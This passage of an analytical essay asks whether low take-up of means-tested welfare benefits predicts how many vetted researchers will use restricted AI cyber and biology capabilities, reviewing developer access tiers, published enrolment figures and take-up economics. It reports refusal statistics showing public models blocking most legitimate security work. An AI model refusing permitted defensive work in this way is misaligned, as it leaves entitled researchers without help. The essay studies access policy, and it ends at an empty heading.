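# Does low take-up of means-tested benefits predict how many vetted researchers will use restricted AI capabilities?

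## Gated welfare benefits and gated AI capabilities

Means-tested benefits are public aid that governments grant only to people whose income or assets fall below a limit. Many eligible people never claim them, and economists have been trying to explain this since at least the early 1980s. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic now similarly restrict some of their models' cybersecurity and biology capabilities to people and organisations that apply and pass a check. One could predict from this similarity that many researchers who would pass the check will never use the access, for the same reasons that keep poor households from claiming aid.

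If the prediction is right, developers' safeguards hinder defence and science more than their designers assume. The safeguards are training that makes a model refuse risky requests and automatic filters that block them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on the company's public models block most cyber work, but a separate programme lets vetted professionals do that work. The programme's benefit depends on how many of them use it. Suppose the safeguards hinder 1,000 honest security researchers. If 900 of them obtain access and use it, 100 are left with a weaker tool, but if only 300 do, 700 are left with it and attackers are no more restricted than before.

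The stakes look large in cybersecurity. According to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), Anthropic's first restricted programme helped uncover more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities. Attackers may soon be able to use AI for hacking without anyone's approval. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI expected many models with cyber skills to become widely available soon, including open-weight models, which people can download and run without the developer's permission. But researchers who only review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts lose nothing by not applying, because Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires no special access for that work.

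### Claiming a benefit, and not claiming it

To claim a means-tested benefit, a person has to learn that it exists and suspect that they qualify. They then fill in an application, document their income and family circumstances, perhaps travel to an appointment, and wait for the agency to decide. Many agencies repeat the check at intervals, which is called recertification.

The take-up rate is the share of eligible people who receive a benefit, and non-take-up is the share who do not. Eligible people include everyone who meets the conditions, whether or not they apply. In *Take-up of Social Benefits*, Ko and Moffitt (2022) surveyed estimates from around the world and found incomplete take-up to be "the rule rather than the exception". In the United States, food assistance reaches about 83 percent of those eligible, while the main cash programme for poor families reaches 28 percent.

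Ko and Moffitt sort the explanations into a handful of causes:

- The gain may be too small, or the need too brief, to justify the effort.
- People may not know about the programme, or may wrongly believe that they do not qualify.
- Applying takes time, paperwork and sometimes money.
- Claiming may carry stigma, meaning shame or the expectation that others will disapprove.
- The agency may turn down people who are in fact eligible.

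Researchers use the term administrative burden for the learning, paperwork and psychological strain that a programme imposes on people. They call a burden an ordeal when it separates applicants who persist from those who give up, whether or not anyone designed it to.

A short model in Ko and Moffitt's survey puts these causes together. Let *B* be the benefit and *C* the time and money that applying takes. Leaving out some terms, the value of applying is

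*V*₁ = [*U*(on the programme, with *B*) − *U*′(*C*)] − *U*(off the programme)

where *U* is the person's wellbeing, with any stigma already subtracted, and *U*′ is the loss from going through the application. A second quantity, *V*₂, is the value to the programme's operator of having that person enrolled, which depends on the eligibility rules and on the operator's own preferences. Both sides make errors, *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, because neither has full information. The person receives the benefit only if *V*₁ + *ε*₁ and *V*₂ + *ε*₂ are both positive. Econometricians call this a double-hurdle model, and it fits an AI access programme without much alteration: the researcher has to want access enough to apply, and the developer has to agree.

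There is less agreement about which cause matters most. In the review *The take up of social benefits*, Currie ranks concrete transaction costs well above stigma and missing information for most people, but cautions that shortening a form or opening another office may have little effect by itself because other barriers remain. In *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, Lasky Fink et al. (2026) likewise note that efforts to cut burdens have had mixed results and have not closed the gaps, and they propose that a fuller account of stigma would help explain why. Ko and Moffitt think the answer differs from programme to programme. The ranking matters a good deal for AI access because vetting clearly involves paperwork, but it is much less obvious why a security professional would feel ashamed of passing it.

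### Why developers restrict cyber and biology capabilities

Security work is dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve defenders and attackers. OpenAI gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The same request could come from someone who wants to patch the flaws or someone who wants to break into another person's system. Biology raises the same difficulty with worse possible outcomes, since knowledge that helps a scientist develop a treatment can also help someone build a weapon. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company first treated a model as highly capable in biology in July 2025 and switched on stronger safeguards then.

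When a request does not reveal its purpose, a developer can refuse everyone, serve everyone, or vet applicants by checking their identity, affiliation, purpose and security before granting access. Tiered access extends vetting by giving users more of the restricted capabilities as they pass stricter checks. The underlying model can stay the same. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted organisations that shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, but has different safeguards.

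Three policy proposals underlie these arrangements. The first would have AI developers adopt the know-your-customer checks used in banking and establish who their users are before giving them access to risky capabilities. The second, differential access, goes further and asks developers to deliberately favour defenders. Developers would promote wide use of low-risk capabilities, control who can use riskier ones, and deny all but a few users access to the most dangerous. Advocates concede that controlling access to the riskier capabilities is costly to administer and may reduce adoption. They also point out that many defenders lack the staff and expertise to use AI tools even when access is unrestricted. The third proposal would create verified-researcher tiers for biology, in which scientists get fuller answers once the developer has confirmed their institution, project and biosafety arrangements.

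### The programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026, and by May it had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with an example. When a user requested a working exploit for a published software flaw, the default GPT-5.5 refused, but the version for vetted users wrote it. When the user then asked to try the exploit on a live target, the version for vetted users also refused. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model in limited preview, complied.

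The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August 10. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on several general-purpose models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security research, and only organisations can apply for it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test that shows a large gap between the tiers on advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent of these requests, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0 percent under Blue and 1.5 percent with no special access. According to OpenAI's help page, Blue leaves the standard safeguards in place on the company's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

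Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on April 7, first gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations. Anthropic selected the members, so the project is a poor match for a benefit that eligible people can choose whether to claim.

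The Cyber Verification Program is the closer match, because people apply to it. It originally offered vetted defenders a single level of access, with looser safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 6, 2026, it has had three tiers, all including the Mythos models. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and is the only tier open to individuals. Red Team Access covers exploit development and penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government review applications for this tier together, and Glasswing's members are moving into it.

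OpenAI has several access routes for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions with service agreements. GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology and drug discovery, followed in April 2026. In late May, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors access for developers of tools against biological threats, and opened the model to selected government partners. GPT-Rosalind left its research preview on September 11, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), and eligible organisations worldwide can now request access. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for university laboratories.

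Anthropic introduced restricted access for biology later. Its *Expanding support for scientists* explains that the public Fable models block professional queries in biology and drug development. Life scientists can now apply for the Mythos models through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

Approval leads less directly to use in the cyber programmes than it does for a cash benefit, which arrives once the agency approves the claim. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so an organisation's administrator must enable it after approval. Anthropic likewise requires an administrator to assign access on most of its products. A programme could therefore approve many people and still have few active users, meaning people who use their access regularly.

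### The argument and its two readings

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between gated welfare benefits and gated AI capabilities. The research on take-up deals with public aid, and AI developers describe their access programmes without mentioning that research. The closest they come is OpenAI's acknowledgement that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The argument that follows is therefore a reconstruction to be tested rather than a position that somebody already defends.

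1. Many people who are eligible for means-tested benefits do not claim them.
2. The causes are identifiable costs: missing information, paperwork, stigma, and gains too small to justify the trouble.
3. Vetted access to AI capabilities imposes similar costs on eligible researchers.
4. So many eligible researchers will not use it.

The first premise is well established. The factors listed in the second are too, though their relative weights are disputed. The third is plausible for paperwork, since both companies ask for identity checks and security measures, but doubtful for stigma.

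The conclusion also needs a premise about the size of the cost relative to the benefit, because premise 3 covers only the kind of cost. In Ko and Moffitt's model, a large *C* does not deter anyone whose *B* is larger. A penetration tester whose model refuses half of each day's work might put up with a long application, while a programmer who meets two refusals a year probably would not put up with a short one.

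The second hurdle also limits the comparison with welfare. Ko and Moffitt regard incomplete take-up as a puzzle mainly in open-ended entitlements, where everyone who qualifies and applies gets the benefit. US housing aid reaches only 21 percent of eligible households, mainly because there are too few homes and vouchers. AI access is not an entitlement either. OpenAI calls Daybreak access limited, and neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees it. Low use of such a programme could mean that researchers did not apply or that the developer rejected them, and the welfare analogy predicts only how many will not apply.

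The argument's strength also depends on whether take-up rates carry over from benefits to AI access, or only the causes of low take-up. If the rates carry over and half of eligible households go without a benefit, then roughly half of eligible researchers will go without access. If only the causes carry over, benefits research can suggest where a programme is likely to lose people and which changes might bring them back, but it cannot be used to predict how many researchers will use the capabilities.

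It is hard to predict how many vetted researchers will use restricted AI capabilities from welfare take-up, because there is no single take-up rate to use. The main US cash programme for poor families reached 82 percent of those eligible before the reforms of 1996. Its successor, which has work requirements, time limits and lower benefits, reaches 28 percent. If new rules can lower take-up that much within one country's aid for poor families, a rate taken from a welfare programme reflects that programme more than it predicts what security researchers or biologists will do.

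The weak reading is consistent with this, and the collapse after 1996 gives it some support because it suggests that people respond to what a programme demands and offers. If the reading is right, applications should rise when a developer drops a requirement or sends a reminder, and the researchers whose work the safeguards seldom block should be the least likely to apply. It would fail if the burdens of applying were real but fell on somebody else, such as a university compliance office that fills in the forms.

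## How take-up is counted, and what the AI programmes' figures show

A take-up rate is the number of recipients divided by the number of people eligible. Agencies can usually count the people they pay, but they seldom have a list of those who qualify and never applied. Researchers therefore have to estimate the eligible population, and their choice of method can change the rate substantially. Both numbers are missing for the AI programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several figures on enrolment and use since April 2026, but none is a count of active users, and neither company appears to have estimated how many researchers would qualify.

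### Estimating who is eligible for a benefit

Most studies begin with a household survey of people's income, family and benefits. The researchers apply the programme's rules to each household and count those that seem to qualify. Ko and Moffitt describe many possible errors in this method. Programmes usually subtract deductions from a family's gross income before comparing it with the limit, and surveys often miss those deductions. Many programmes also cap savings and other assets, which surveys measure badly. The agency may assess income over six months while the survey covers a different period, or the programme may count people as two families when the survey counts them as one household.

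An agency's payment records may be more accurate than people's answers about what they receive, but they do not cover people who never claimed, so researchers still need a survey to estimate the denominator, the number of eligible people. In some places they can also use official registers of family income, such as tax records.

Even random errors in reported income can lower the estimated take-up rate. Suppose that 1,000 households qualify for a benefit and 800 receive it, so the true rate is 80 percent. If a survey understates the income of 100 households just above the limit, none of which claims, they look eligible and the estimate falls to 800 out of 1,100, or 73 percent. If the survey also overstates the income of 100 households that do qualify, 80 of which receive the benefit, and the researchers drop them as ineligible, the estimate becomes 720 out of 1,000, or 72 percent. The second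 error does not offset the first because the households it removes claim at the same 80 percent rate as eligible households overall. Most studies find some recipients who seem not to qualify. The survey may be wrong about them, or the agency may have paid them by mistake.

Better data would not always settle who counts as eligible. Some programmes require claimants to work or look for a job. A person who is poor enough but does not comply could count as ineligible, or as an eligible person whom the requirement keeps out. Ko and Moffitt accept that one can argue for either. In practice, most studies check only income and simple facts such as age and family structure, so they include people who fail the other conditions in the denominator as non-claimants. The choice matters even more for AI programmes, because developers attach many such conditions to access.

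### Take-up rates around the world

Take-up estimates in Ko and Moffitt's 2022 survey vary widely. Take-up of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, reached about 83 percent after the government widened eligibility and removed some administrative barriers, but 7 million eligible people still go without it. Take-up of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements low earnings through the tax system, is about 80 percent. Companies in low-income neighbourhoods help families file their tax returns for a fee, and most of the people who miss the credit have not filed a return. Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for the poor, reached around 46 percent of eligible adults and 65 percent of eligible children between 2014 and 2017, although Medicaid studies are hard to compare because they use different definitions.

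In other rich countries, take-up exceeds 80 percent in some programmes. Many more are close to 50 percent, a fairly large number fall between 32 and 37 percent, and a few are below 30. The high British rates exclude pensioners. Official estimates of take-up for Pension Credit, which tops up low retirement incomes in the UK, were around two-thirds in the early 2020s. In the Netherlands, take-up exceeds 80 percent for some benefits, but estimates for schemes run by municipalities range from 20 to 70 percent.

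Take-up depends partly on how a government runs the programme. It is typically high where the tax authority administers the benefit or the state already holds records on most of the population. In the Netherlands, for example, people apply for housing benefit through a government system that already has some of their information. The lowest rates are mostly in traditional, locally run programmes, where people have to apply on their own initiative and procedures for applying and recertifying are not standardised. Ko and Moffitt think administrative barriers are probably the reason, though they add that such programmes may also carry more stigma than a tax credit.

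The AI programmes are more like the locally run schemes than a tax credit. Researchers must apply on their own initiative, and each developer has its own forms and evidence requirements. These requirements are a reason to expect incomplete take-up, but they give little idea of the rate, because take-up of programmes that require an application ranges from below 30 percent to 83 percent for SNAP.

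### What the developers have published

The developers' figures measure several different things. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gave a target size for a programme the company was scaling up. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) combined a count of approvals with a looser claim about use. Two other figures concern intensity, meaning how much work members do with the models. One is the number of vulnerabilities Project Glasswing found, reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The other, from OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, is a count of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

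| Date in 2026 | Programme | Published figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Project Glasswing | Roughly 50 initial partners with access | Approvals | Anthropic |
| April 14 | Trusted Access for Cyber | "Thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams | Target | OpenAI |
| June 2 | Project Glasswing | About 150 more organisations, once they meet security requirements | Target | Anthropic |
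| June 2 | Project Glasswing | Every initial member using the model at large scale within weeks | Use | Anthropic |
| September 3 | Daybreak | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces | Approvals | OpenAI |
| September 3 | Daybreak | "Thousands of defenders" using it | Use, without an exact count | OpenAI |
| October 6 | Project Glasswing | At least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July | Intensity | The Hacker News |
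| November 17 | Daybreak, at NATO | Up to 300 billion tokens a month | Intensity | OpenAI |

OpenAI's September figure is the largest count of approvals, but it is hard to interpret. It combines organisations and workspaces, and one organisation may have several, so fewer than 2,000 organisations may have joined. If "thousands of defenders" means 2,000 to 10,000 people, each approved organisation or workspace has one to five users on average. Each may have a few specialists who do the work, or a small number of organisations may have large teams using Daybreak while many approved ones hardly use it.

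The September figure may not include people who joined as individuals, and some of them may since have lost access. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, existing individual users had until October 1 to meet new requirements, including a physical security key for signing in. OpenAI has not published a later total. It released its newest specialised model in November, and *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reported only that "a limited number of customers" in Daybreak Red would get it first.

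Take-up in Glasswing looks much higher. Anthropic reported that every initial member was soon using the model at large scale, which would mean that nearly everyone with access became an active user. But Anthropic had chosen the members and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the project, and many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public announcement. Their experience is weak evidence about an independent researcher who finds an application form and has to pay for a subscription. The 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June each had to meet security requirements before gaining access, so that figure is a target, and adding it to the first 50 doesn't show that 200 organisations had the model.

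Anthropic has published rules for the Cyber Verification Program but no enrolment total. Its limits of 75 approved users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access apply to each organisation separately, so they don't show how many people are enrolled overall. The company attributes slow reviews for Red Team Access to high demand, which suggests that many organisations are applying, but it doesn't say how many.

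Some figures in the announcements do not measure vetted access. The more than 1,000 open-source projects in OpenAI's April post received free security scanning. The more than 150 organisations in its September post joined a public call for action on cyber defence. That figure is easy to confuse with the 150 organisations that Anthropic was adding to Glasswing.

### What a count of approvals hides

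Everyone who receives a cash benefit gets some money, but a researcher can be approved for an AI programme and still not get the capability they applied for. The Hacker News reported a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity evaluation. With no special access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they still blocked 46 of the 50. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

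An organisation that applies for Red Team Access and already qualifies for Defense Access, the lower tier, receives Defense Access while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. A total for the whole programme would therefore include both some penetration testers whom the safeguards still stop most of the time and people whose work Defense Access covers well, such as malware analysts. Measuring whether vetting restores what the safeguards take away would require a count for each tier, and preferably the share of approved users whose requests still fail.

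Counting approvals can also understate a programme's reach. More than 35 products and services from OpenAI's partners now use Daybreak's cyber models, so a water utility could benefit from those models without applying for anything. Anthropic similarly lets approved security firms use Claude on a client's behalf, provided the firm's staff review the results and the client never prompts the model. Neither the utility nor the client would be counted as an approved user. A benefit agency rarely faces this problem, because a household that never claims normally receives nothing.

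### Why vulnerabilities and tokens do not count users

Glasswing's total of 129,000 verified vulnerabilities shows heavy use of the access, but not how many organisations account for it. A few members with large codebases and automated scanning could have found most of the vulnerabilities. Dividing the total by the number of members would not give an average per member, because Anthropic surveyed only some partners. It expects the true number to be at least five times higher.

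Finding vulnerabilities also does not by itself make software safer. The security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by early November (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Anthropic had made 7,349 of these public and marked 217 as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Some fixes may be missing from that record, but these numbers suggest that a programme could have many active users and a very large output while most of the flaws remain unfixed. Anthropic itself wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become harder than finding them.

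NATO's token volume has the same limitation. Three hundred billion tokens a month is about 10 billion a day. That could come from 100 analysts who each use 100 million tokens a day by running automated agents, or from 10,000 who each use 1 million. These rates are invented, but they show how widely the number of users could vary for the same volume. OpenAI also gave the volume as "up to" 300 billion, so it describes the busiest month, and a typical month may be lower.

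### Why nobody can yet compute a take-up rate

Even an exact count of active users would give only the numerator of the take-up rate. Analysts would have to estimate the denominator as they do for SNAP, by applying the programme's rules to each person in a sample and counting those who qualify. Ko and Moffitt point out that this works poorly when rules are vague and officials use their own judgement, because a survey cannot reproduce those judgements. The AI programmes also leave a good deal to judgement. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from each type of Red Team applicant, but it warns that matching a description does not guarantee approval, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A researcher's eligibility is often unknown until the company decides on an application, and it remains unknown if the researcher never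 applies.

This could change. In April, OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access and planned to automate the decisions over time. If it published the full criteria and applied them mechanically, a survey of security professionals could estimate how many meet them.

Anyone measuring take-up would still have to decide whether to treat security requirements as part of eligibility or as a burden of applying. OpenAI asks individual users for a physical security key. Suppose that the safeguards hinder 10,000 researchers, that 4,000 of them own such a key, and that 2,000 use the programme. Take-up is 50 percent if owning a key is part of eligibility and 20 percent if it is a burden of applying. Work requirements in welfare raise the same choice, but the case for counting the key as a burden is stronger because a researcher can simply buy one. A study that counted only researchers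 who already owned a key would leave out those the requirement had put off, making the requirement seem harmless.

Eligibility for these programmes is also a poor guide to need, whereas a means test at least tries to select people who are short of money. Defense Access is open to security teams and to other employees who regularly do security work, including some who only review code or sort alerts and have little reason to apply. A freelance penetration tester may need access but cannot apply for Red Team Access as an individual, however often the safeguards block their work. Dividing users by everyone who meets the published criteria would treat the reviewers' not applying as a failure of the programme and leave out the freelancer.

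Estimates of how many people need access vary widely. OpenAI wrote in *Cyber Safety*, during the pilot, that its goal was for "very few users" to need to join. Advocates of differential access write of tens of thousands of skilled defenders. In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic were describing different groups. OpenAI meant the people its filters would still obstruct after it had improved them. Anthropic meant everyone who will need strong tools as attackers acquire them, and it hoped to serve many of those people through a general release with better safeguards. Anthropic's estimate also combined organisations and individuals.

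To illustrate the use of different denominators, suppose a programme has 2,000 active users. This figure is invented and counts people, whereas OpenAI's figure of 2,000 counts approved organisations and workspaces.

| People who need access | Take-up rate with 2,000 active users |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40% |
| 20,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

A rate of 40 percent would be higher than that of several European benefits, and 2 percent would be lower than any rate in Ko and Moffitt's discussion of rich countries. Yet the programme is the same in every row. A critic could choose the largest denominator to argue that vetting fails, a developer could choose the smallest to argue that it works, and current evidence would not refute either of them.

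Dividing by a number that is easier to find, such as all the security professionals in a country, gives what Ko and Moffitt call a coverage rate, which they distinguish from take-up. A low coverage rate could mean that vetting puts people off, but it could equally mean that few professionals do work that the safeguards block.

Low enrolment could also be a sign of success, because OpenAI planned to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on single requests, so that fewer honest users would lose capabilities in the first place. If the safeguards hinder 20,000 honest researchers and 2,000 of them use the programme, the take-up rate is 10 percent. If more accurate filters reduce the number hindered to 4,000, and 1,600 of those use the programme, enrolment falls by a fifth but the take-up rate rises to 40 percent. The number of honest researchers left with a weaker tool drops from 18,000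 to 2,400, and that number matters more for defence than enrolment or the take-up rate.

### From hearing of a programme to using it

A single rate also doesn't show where a programme loses people. A researcher has to hear about the programme, apply, get approved and then use the access regularly. Multiplying the pass rates for each stage, if they were known, would give the overall rate.

This illustration starts with 10,000 hypothetical researchers whose work the safeguards block. The percentages are invented, and each applies to the people who passed the previous stage.

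| Stage | Share who pass | Researchers left |
|---|---|---|
| Know about the programme | 90% | 9,000 |
| Apply | 50% | 4,500 |
| Obtain approval | 80% | 3,600 |
| Use the access regularly | 70% | 2,520 |

About 25 percent of the people the programme could help end up using the access, although no stage loses more than half of those who reach it. This is one reason to take the worry about low take-up seriously, even without an analogy to welfare.

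A benefit's take-up rate counts the people who receive it, and a cash benefit requires no further step. The matching figure for the AI programme is the 36 percent of researchers who obtain approval. Comparing the 25 percent who are active users with a welfare rate holds the programme to a stricter standard. The rate also depends on how rejected applicants are treated. If only researchers whom the developer would approve are eligible, and it would approve 80 percent of the non-applicants as well, the eligible population falls from 10,000 to 8,000. Approved users are then 45 percent of it and active users 31.5 percent. The same behaviour can therefore give a rate of 25, 31.5, 36 or 45 percent, depending on who counts as eligible and whether take-up means approval or active use.

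In this example the largest loss comes when people decide whether to apply. If 75 percent of those who know about the programme applied, instead of 50, the final share would rise from 25 to about 38 percent. It would rise to only 28 percent if every researcher knew about the programme, to 31.5 percent if every applicant were approved, and to 36 percent if every approved researcher used the access. The order would change with different numbers, and a programme that few people had heard of would gain most from publicity.

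The calculation assumes that changing one stage leaves the others unchanged, which is probably wrong. Researchers who complete a demanding application are likely to be the ones the safeguards hinder most, so nearly all of them may use the access. A shorter form would bring in people who need it less, and the share of approved researchers who become active would fall. Total use would still rise, but by less than the calculation suggests. Glasswing is the opposite extreme from a short form, since Anthropic chose members with an obvious use for the model and reported that all the initial ones used it.

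OpenAI and Anthropic could calculate the approval and regular-use shares from their own records. They could also partly estimate the share who apply, by checking how many of the accounts blocked by their safeguards later request access. But the blocked accounts include attackers, and they leave out researchers who never typed the request because they expected a refusal, or who had already moved to another company's model. Counting those researchers would require a survey of security professionals who never applied.

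## What access is worth to a researcher who has alternatives

A household that goes without a cash benefit usually has nothing to replace it. A security researcher who never applies for restricted access can keep using the public model, switch to another company's, run an open-weight model or do the work without AI. Whether the researcher applies therefore depends on how much better restricted access is than the best of these options, and the difference can be small even if the restricted model is excellent.

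### The decision to apply

By the same logic as Ko and Moffitt's model of claiming, a researcher applies for AI access if

*p* × (*R* − *O*) > *L* + *A* + *S*

where

- *p* is the chance of approval, as the researcher estimates it;
- *R* is the value of restricted access for as long as the researcher expects to need it, minus its price;
- *O* is the value of the best other option over the same period, also minus its price;
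- *L* is the cost of learning about the programme and its rules;
- *A* is the time and money that applying takes;
- *S* is the cost of any stigma.

Suppose that access would save a researcher 40 hours over the next year, that the best alternative would save 25, and that the chance of approval is 70 percent. The expected gain from applying is 0.7 × (40 − 25) = 10.5 hours. If learning about the programme and applying take 12 hours, the researcher can expect to lose time by applying. If the alternative saves only 10 hours, the expected gain is 0.7 × 30 = 21 hours, and applying makes sense. The researcher breaks even when the alternative saves about 23 hours.

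The researcher who sensibly goes without access loses 15 hours a year rather than 40. Counting every eligible non-user as losing the full value of access would therefore exaggerate how much vetting harms defence.

The gain from access is the difference between the hours the two models save, so a modest change in either model can change the gain a lot. If the restricted model improves by 10 percent, from 40 hours saved to 44, its gain over an alternative that saves 25 hours rises from 15 hours to 19, or by 27 percent. If the alternative improves by 10 percent instead, the gain falls by 17 percent. New models appear every few months, so a researcher who has good reason to apply now may have little reason six months later.

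Price belongs inside the brackets because only approved applicants pay it. So does any other condition that takes effect only on approval, such as letting the developer keep records of the researcher's work. Applicants spend hours on the form whether or not they are approved, so that time belongs outside the brackets.

Ko and Moffitt acknowledge that their model leaves out how wrongful rejections affect people's willingness to apply. They point to a model by Kleven and Kopczuk in which people consider their chances of being approved. *Eligibility, experience rating, and take-up* (2020) offers some evidence of such an effect, reporting lower take-up of unemployment insurance in US states that wrongly deny more claims.

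### Do people claim larger benefits more often?

In almost all the studies of eligible people that Ko and Moffitt survey, take-up rises with the amount on offer. In many, it is also lower among people who earn more and higher among the unemployed. These estimates may be biased, because people can affect their own eligibility by working more or less, but their direction is consistent.

Some studies also calculate the share of the available money that people claim, which is typically higher than the share of eligible people who claim. In Austria in 2003, 44 percent of those eligible for social assistance claimed it, but they received 52 percent of the available money. Those who didn't claim were entitled to smaller sums on average.

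The gap between take-up and the share of potential benefit delivered could be much wider for AI access than for means-tested benefits if a few specialists do most of the work that the safeguards block. For example, 100 researchers might be eligible, of whom 20 would each save 100 hours a year and 80 would each save 10. If 16 of the first group and 8 of the second use the programme, take-up is 24 percent, but those users save 60 percent of the hours that full take-up would save.

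The most precise estimate of how benefit size affects take-up comes from unemployment insurance in Washington State. McQuillan and Moore (2025), in *Incomplete and Endogenous Take-Up of Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, matched employment records from 2010 to 2019 with claims records. The weekly benefit rises with a worker's past earnings up to a maximum and then stays flat. The relationship between earnings and take-up bends at the same point, as it should if the amount affects claiming. The bend also moved when the state's benefit schedule changed, so it is unlikely that some other characteristic of workers at that earnings level caused it.

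McQuillan and Moore estimate that a 10 percent larger weekly benefit raises take-up by 4.7 percent. If half of eligible workers claim, take-up would rise from 50 to about 52 percent. Two-thirds of the effect came from more people filing a first claim, and the rest from claimants being more likely to complete the later steps. Researchers who would gain more from AI access may similarly be more likely both to apply and to finish their applications.

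Take-up also depends on how long people need a benefit or can receive it. Anderson and Meyer (1994), in *Unemployment Insurance Benefits and Takeup Rates*, found that people with short spells of unemployment were less likely to file. Anderson and Meyer (1997), in *Unemployment Insurance Takeup Rates and the After-Tax Value of Benefits*, found that the weekly amount had a strong effect and the maximum period for which a worker could draw it had a smaller one. For a researcher, how long the need will last probably matters most. Suppose access would save someone 15 hours a year, applying takes 12 hours, and the chance of approval is 70 percent. The expected saving from one year's use is 10.5 hours, so applying is not worthwhile. Over two years it is 21 hours, so applying is worthwhile if the developer does not require a second application.

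Unemployment insurance is not means-tested, and Ko and Moffitt leave such programmes out of their survey because they think take-up works differently there. So the 4.7 percent figure should not be applied to food assistance, let alone to AI access. The evidence does support the weaker claim that people respond to the size of the gain, and surveys of non-claimants are consistent with it. Many eligible people in several European countries told interviewers that they did not need the benefit. In one US city, researchers interviewed a small sample of families who seemed eligible for food assistance but had not applied, and most said that applying was too much hassle or not worth it.

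The study of that city also found that families who stood to receive more were more likely to find out whether they qualified. Some people may therefore be unaware of a programme because they have little to gain from it. If a developer surveyed eligible researchers and found that half had never heard of its programme, it could not assume that telling them about it would lead many of them to join.

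### The gain depends on the tier

OpenAI's August 2026 test of advanced cybersecurity requests shows how much *R* can vary within one programme. The last column applies the published rates to a hypothetical researcher who makes 200 such requests a year.

| Model and access | Share answered | Answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | 4 |
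| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% | 115 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red | 95.0% | 190 |

Blue would give this researcher only one more answer a year, so even a very short application would hardly be worth completing, and shortening it would not raise take-up much among people who do this kind of work. Blue removes the separate filters that screen requests, but the general model still refuses most of these requests itself. OpenAI trained the specialised model to refuse fewer of them.

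For a specialist, the gain from the higher tier may be very large. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. In a testimonial that OpenAI published, he said the model needed less than a day for tasks that earlier models failed to finish over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose which testimonials to publish, so this is better evidence of what is possible than of the typical gain.

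The test is limited because OpenAI ran it internally and counted completed requests without measuring whether the results saved anyone time. OpenAI also chose the kind of requests that Red is meant to serve, so the 2 percent figure is weak evidence of Blue's value for routine defence, where the filters that Blue removes may be the main obstacle.

Most defenders probably do that routine work. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, it wrote that the vetted version of its general model could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work, including code review, malware analysis and checking that a patch works. It said specialised access became relevant only if the model still refused authorised work, as happens in penetration testing. OpenAI also decides who gets which tier, and it published no response rates for routine requests that would let outsiders check these claims.

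In OpenAI's own evaluations, the specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, beat the general model at turning known flaws into working exploits but did worse at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. A defender whose requests already go through under Blue may therefore gain nothing from Red, or even lose a little. If they don't apply for the higher tier, that is not evidence that its requirements are too strict.

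### Public, rival and open-weight models

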